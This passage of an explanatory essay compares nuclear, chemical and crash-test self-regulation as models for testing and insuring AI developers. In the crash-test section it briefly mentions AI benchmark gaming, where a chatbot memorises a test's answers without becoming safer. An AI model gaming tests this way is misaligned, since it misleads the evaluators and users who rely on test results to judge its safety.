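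INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each plant, usually every two years. Some are full-time inspectors and the rest work at other plants, so they know how a well-run control room works. They watch the staff at work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO sends the report to the company in confidence. It also announces every plant's grade at a private conference of chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Chief executives with poor grades have to face colleagues who know that an accident at one company's plant could close their own.

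Executives told reporters that this pressure matters more than federal authority, fines or public embarrassment. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power, who called chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. Executives have a reason to prefer private criticism to public fines, but secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes to the inspectors.

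Insurance gives operators a financial reason to care about the grades. They jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a plant in Texas set a yearly premium of $4,785,000. It also allowed the insurer to demand up to ten times that amount in addition, or $47.85 million, which it could need after a very expensive accident at another member's plant. The insurer has never used this power, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, and it employs its own engineers to prevent losses. Under federal law, operators can also owe more than $150 million for each of their reactors to cover harm to the public after a serious accident anywhere in the country.

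American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the late 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody has isolated its share. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, also credits the federal regulator and the operators' own safety culture. Operators had a commercial reason to improve too, since a reactor that breaks down less often sells more electricity.

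### The regulator behind INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors and can order them shut down. INPO cannot do that, and unlike FINRA it cannot fine anyone. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the company's two top executives left. Pressure from the rest of the industry worked much better once the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

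INPO can also choose to involve the regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. GAO found in 1991 that the NRC could read INPO's reports but still carried out its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC issued no notice about a hazard because INPO had already warned the operators. The NRC's notices are public and INPO's warnings are not, so in those cases the public received no warning.

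Operators also pay for the state regulator, the NRC, much as listed companies pay for the supervision of their auditors. The NRC charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus an hourly rate for inspections and licensing. These fees cover more than four-fifths of its budget, which is just under $1 billion a year. An operator cannot withhold the fee after a bad inspection or choose a more lenient inspector. If five AI developers each paid $5 million a year, they would raise $25 million, two and a half times what Congress gives the American AI testing centre.

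Fees do not protect the NRC from politicians, however. Congress still decides how much it may spend and, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), has often threatened to cut its budget. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners without giving a reason.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin inner lining still held back the hot, pressurised cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose that water.

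Nuclear Engineering International reported that the corrosion had left visible evidence since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to identify it. INPO's usual schedule would have brought its inspectors to the plant during those years. Because INPO's reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether the inspectors saw the signs, or whether they warned FirstEnergy and were ignored.

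The regulator failed as well. It had wanted plants like this one to stop for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let FirstEnergy keep the plant running until mid-February. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises an official task force's conclusion that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on other plants' experience. Schaefer quotes a critic, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who also pointed to a shortage of inspectors' time. The NRC had paid little attention to Davis-Besse because other plants seemed to need it more.

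In its own report, INPO warned operators that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety and that others might be doing the same. The public learned this only because somebody leaked the report to The New York Times. INPO could have published that general warning without exposing anyone who had spoken to its inspectors in confidence.

### Responsible Care

Chemical makers also suffer from one another's accidents. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

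Members agreed to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study.

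Management scholars King and Lenox examined whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

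To adjust for how poisonous each chemical was, the researchers divided the pounds of it a plant released by the size of spill the law treats as an emergency, which is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 4 = 14. They then estimated a normal score for a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry and in that year, and measured how far the plant was above or below it, so that a large plant would not look badly run just because it was large.

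Members' plants improved more slowly on this measure, by a margin that was small in any one year but statistically significant. For total emissions, weighted in the same way, firms outside the programme sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members sped up theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

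The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer significant, but that comparison relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so most members were probably improving, but no faster than other firms.

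### Why weak firms join

Firms that polluted more than usual for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Large firms and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Dirtier firms could gain from membership without changing anything, because customers and neighbours could not easily tell a company that had rebuilt its waste treatment from one that had only filled in the forms. After an accident, a member could also say that it had followed the industry's accepted practices, which might help it in court and in the press. Cleaner firms had less need of this protection, so they had less reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection, and it gets worse when the body cannot or will not expel members.

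Dirtier firms also had a better reason to join, which was that they had the most to learn. A body that simply excluded bad performers would lose the chance to teach them. The association could have kept that chance by admitting weak firms on condition that they improved by a set date, and having an outsider check.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for his own school, the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that the association responded to the study by changing the programme's leaders, hiring independent verifiers and creating a way to discipline members. He thought early evidence showed that the changes had helped.

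Later research is less encouraging. Third-party certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no clear effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

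One likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, not how much it polluted. The auditors that Illinois will require for AI developers could have the same limitation, since they will mostly check whether a developer follows its own rules.

Economists have also tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins. One estimate, for 1988 to 2001, is that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66.

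The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, so a manager has good reasons to adopt a colleague's advice on preventing one. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, few of whom notice it. If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary body will do more to prevent spectacular failures than to prevent slow or hidden harm.

Responsible Care also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt others in the industry, and that this effect grew after a major crisis but shrank once the programme existed. Investors may have believed that members were safer, or that new regulation was less likely. Either way, companies had a reason to keep paying for the programme, even if it did not reduce pollution.

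### Crash tests for the corner of a car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets minimum safety rules for cars, and carmakers certify that their own models comply. Since the late 1970s the agency has also crash-tested new cars and published the results, now as ratings of one to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, runs its own tests.

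| Frontal test | Who runs it | What hits the barrier | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | NHTSA | The whole front, against a rigid wall | 35 mph |
| Moderate overlap, from 1995 | IIHS | 40% of the front, against a barrier that crumples | 40 mph |
| Small overlap, from 2012 | IIHS | 25% of the front, against a rigid barrier | 40 mph |

Makers redesigned their cars to pass the 1995 test. According to IIHS, the odds of a driver dying in a head-on collision were 74% lower in a car it rated Good than in one it rated Poor. But people still died when only the front corner of a car struck a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats. NHTSA's own researchers had pointed out the problem in 2009.

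A car absorbs most of a frontal impact by crumpling two strong rails behind the bumper. Edmunds' *New crash test shakes up car safety ratings* explains that a blow to the corner misses these rails. The force goes into the front wheel, which can push the cabin wall onto the driver's legs. The car may also swing round, so that the driver's head slides off the airbag.

IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models (Insurance Journal, 2012). Only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 earned a Good rating, and the Infiniti G was rated Acceptable. Four cars were rated Marginal and four Poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. From 2013 IIHS linked a new top award to the test, according to Torque News' *New IIHS front impact test sees luxury cars flunking*.

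Car makers responded in several ways, though no law required them to. They strengthened the frame around the doors so that the cabin kept its shape. They extended the bumper beam or added metal outside the rails, to absorb the impact or push the car sideways off the obstacle. Some also lengthened the side airbags. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those cars then got a Good rating.

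Some carmakers strengthened only the side that the test measured, which at first was the driver's. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with Good ratings on the passenger's side, and only one would have earned a Good rating there. IIHS began rating that side the following year, and makers had to strengthen it too.

AI benchmarks have a similar problem, but a chatbot that has memorised the answers to a test is no safer than before. Carmakers knew exactly how IIHS would crash their cars, and the cars still protected drivers better. IIHS has since estimated that drivers of cars rated Good in this test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated Poor. IIHS can therefore publish its method and use it for years.

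The federal programme moved much more slowly. In December 2015 NHTSA proposed a test in which a moving barrier would strike the front corner of a car at an angle. It planned to introduce the test for 2019 models but did not. When it revised the programme in November 2024, it added ratings for driver-assistance technology and pedestrian protection, but not the corner test. A federal agency has to consult the public before it changes its ratings, and each new administration can change its priorities. IIHS only has to decide on a test and obtain the cars. But NHTSA can order a recall or make a feature compulsory, while IIHS has to rely on buyers to care about its ratings.

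### Why insurers pay for the tests

Suppose a stronger front structure costs $100 a car and saves $150 in injury claims over the car's life. The maker recovers the $100 only if buyers notice the improvement and will pay for it. Insurers pay the claims, so they gain if the maker can be persuaded to add the structure. Because insurers do not sell cars, they lose nothing if a famous brand gets a Poor rating.

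Insurers can free-ride as well, because safer cars reduce claims for every insurer, including those that give IIHS nothing. Competition also forces them to pass on some of their savings to drivers as lower premiums. They pay for the tests anyway, probably because the cost is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars they collect each year. But their interest in safety is limited, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and the victim, her family or a public health programme may bear the rest.

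IIHS can also buy a car from a dealer, so the maker cannot refuse to take part or supply a specially strengthened car. AI testers can do the same with most released models, but not with unreleased ones.

### Who would pay for an AI disaster

No insurer yet has a comparable stake in AI. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining a safety standard and audits with insurance for businesses that use AI agents. But that year several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, which would leave them with no reason to pay for tests of the risks they exclude.

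Car insurers can estimate their losses from millions of past accidents, and one driver's crash does not make another's more likely. AI insurers have few claims to learn from, and thousands of customers may use the same model, so one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once. Insurers are therefore more likely to finance tests for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice, than tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

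Nuclear insurance is a closer model for the most capable systems, because it covers a few companies that each face a small chance of an enormous loss. If five developers owned an insurer together, each might pay a premium of $5 million a year and owe up to $50 million more after a disaster at any of them. Each developer would then have a reason to insist that the others be inspected. The insurer's own engineers could do the inspections, so that rivals did not see one another's secrets. But the extra payments would total $250 million at most, which would cover very little of the harm from an epidemic. The law would probably also have to make membership compulsory, since the most careful developers would not want to insure the least careful.

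Governments would pay much of the cost of the worst disasters, through hospitals, emergency services and support for people who lost their income. This makes them the nearest equivalent to the car insurers and gives them a financial reason to pay for testing. But unlike car insurers, they also want the companies they test to invest in their countries.
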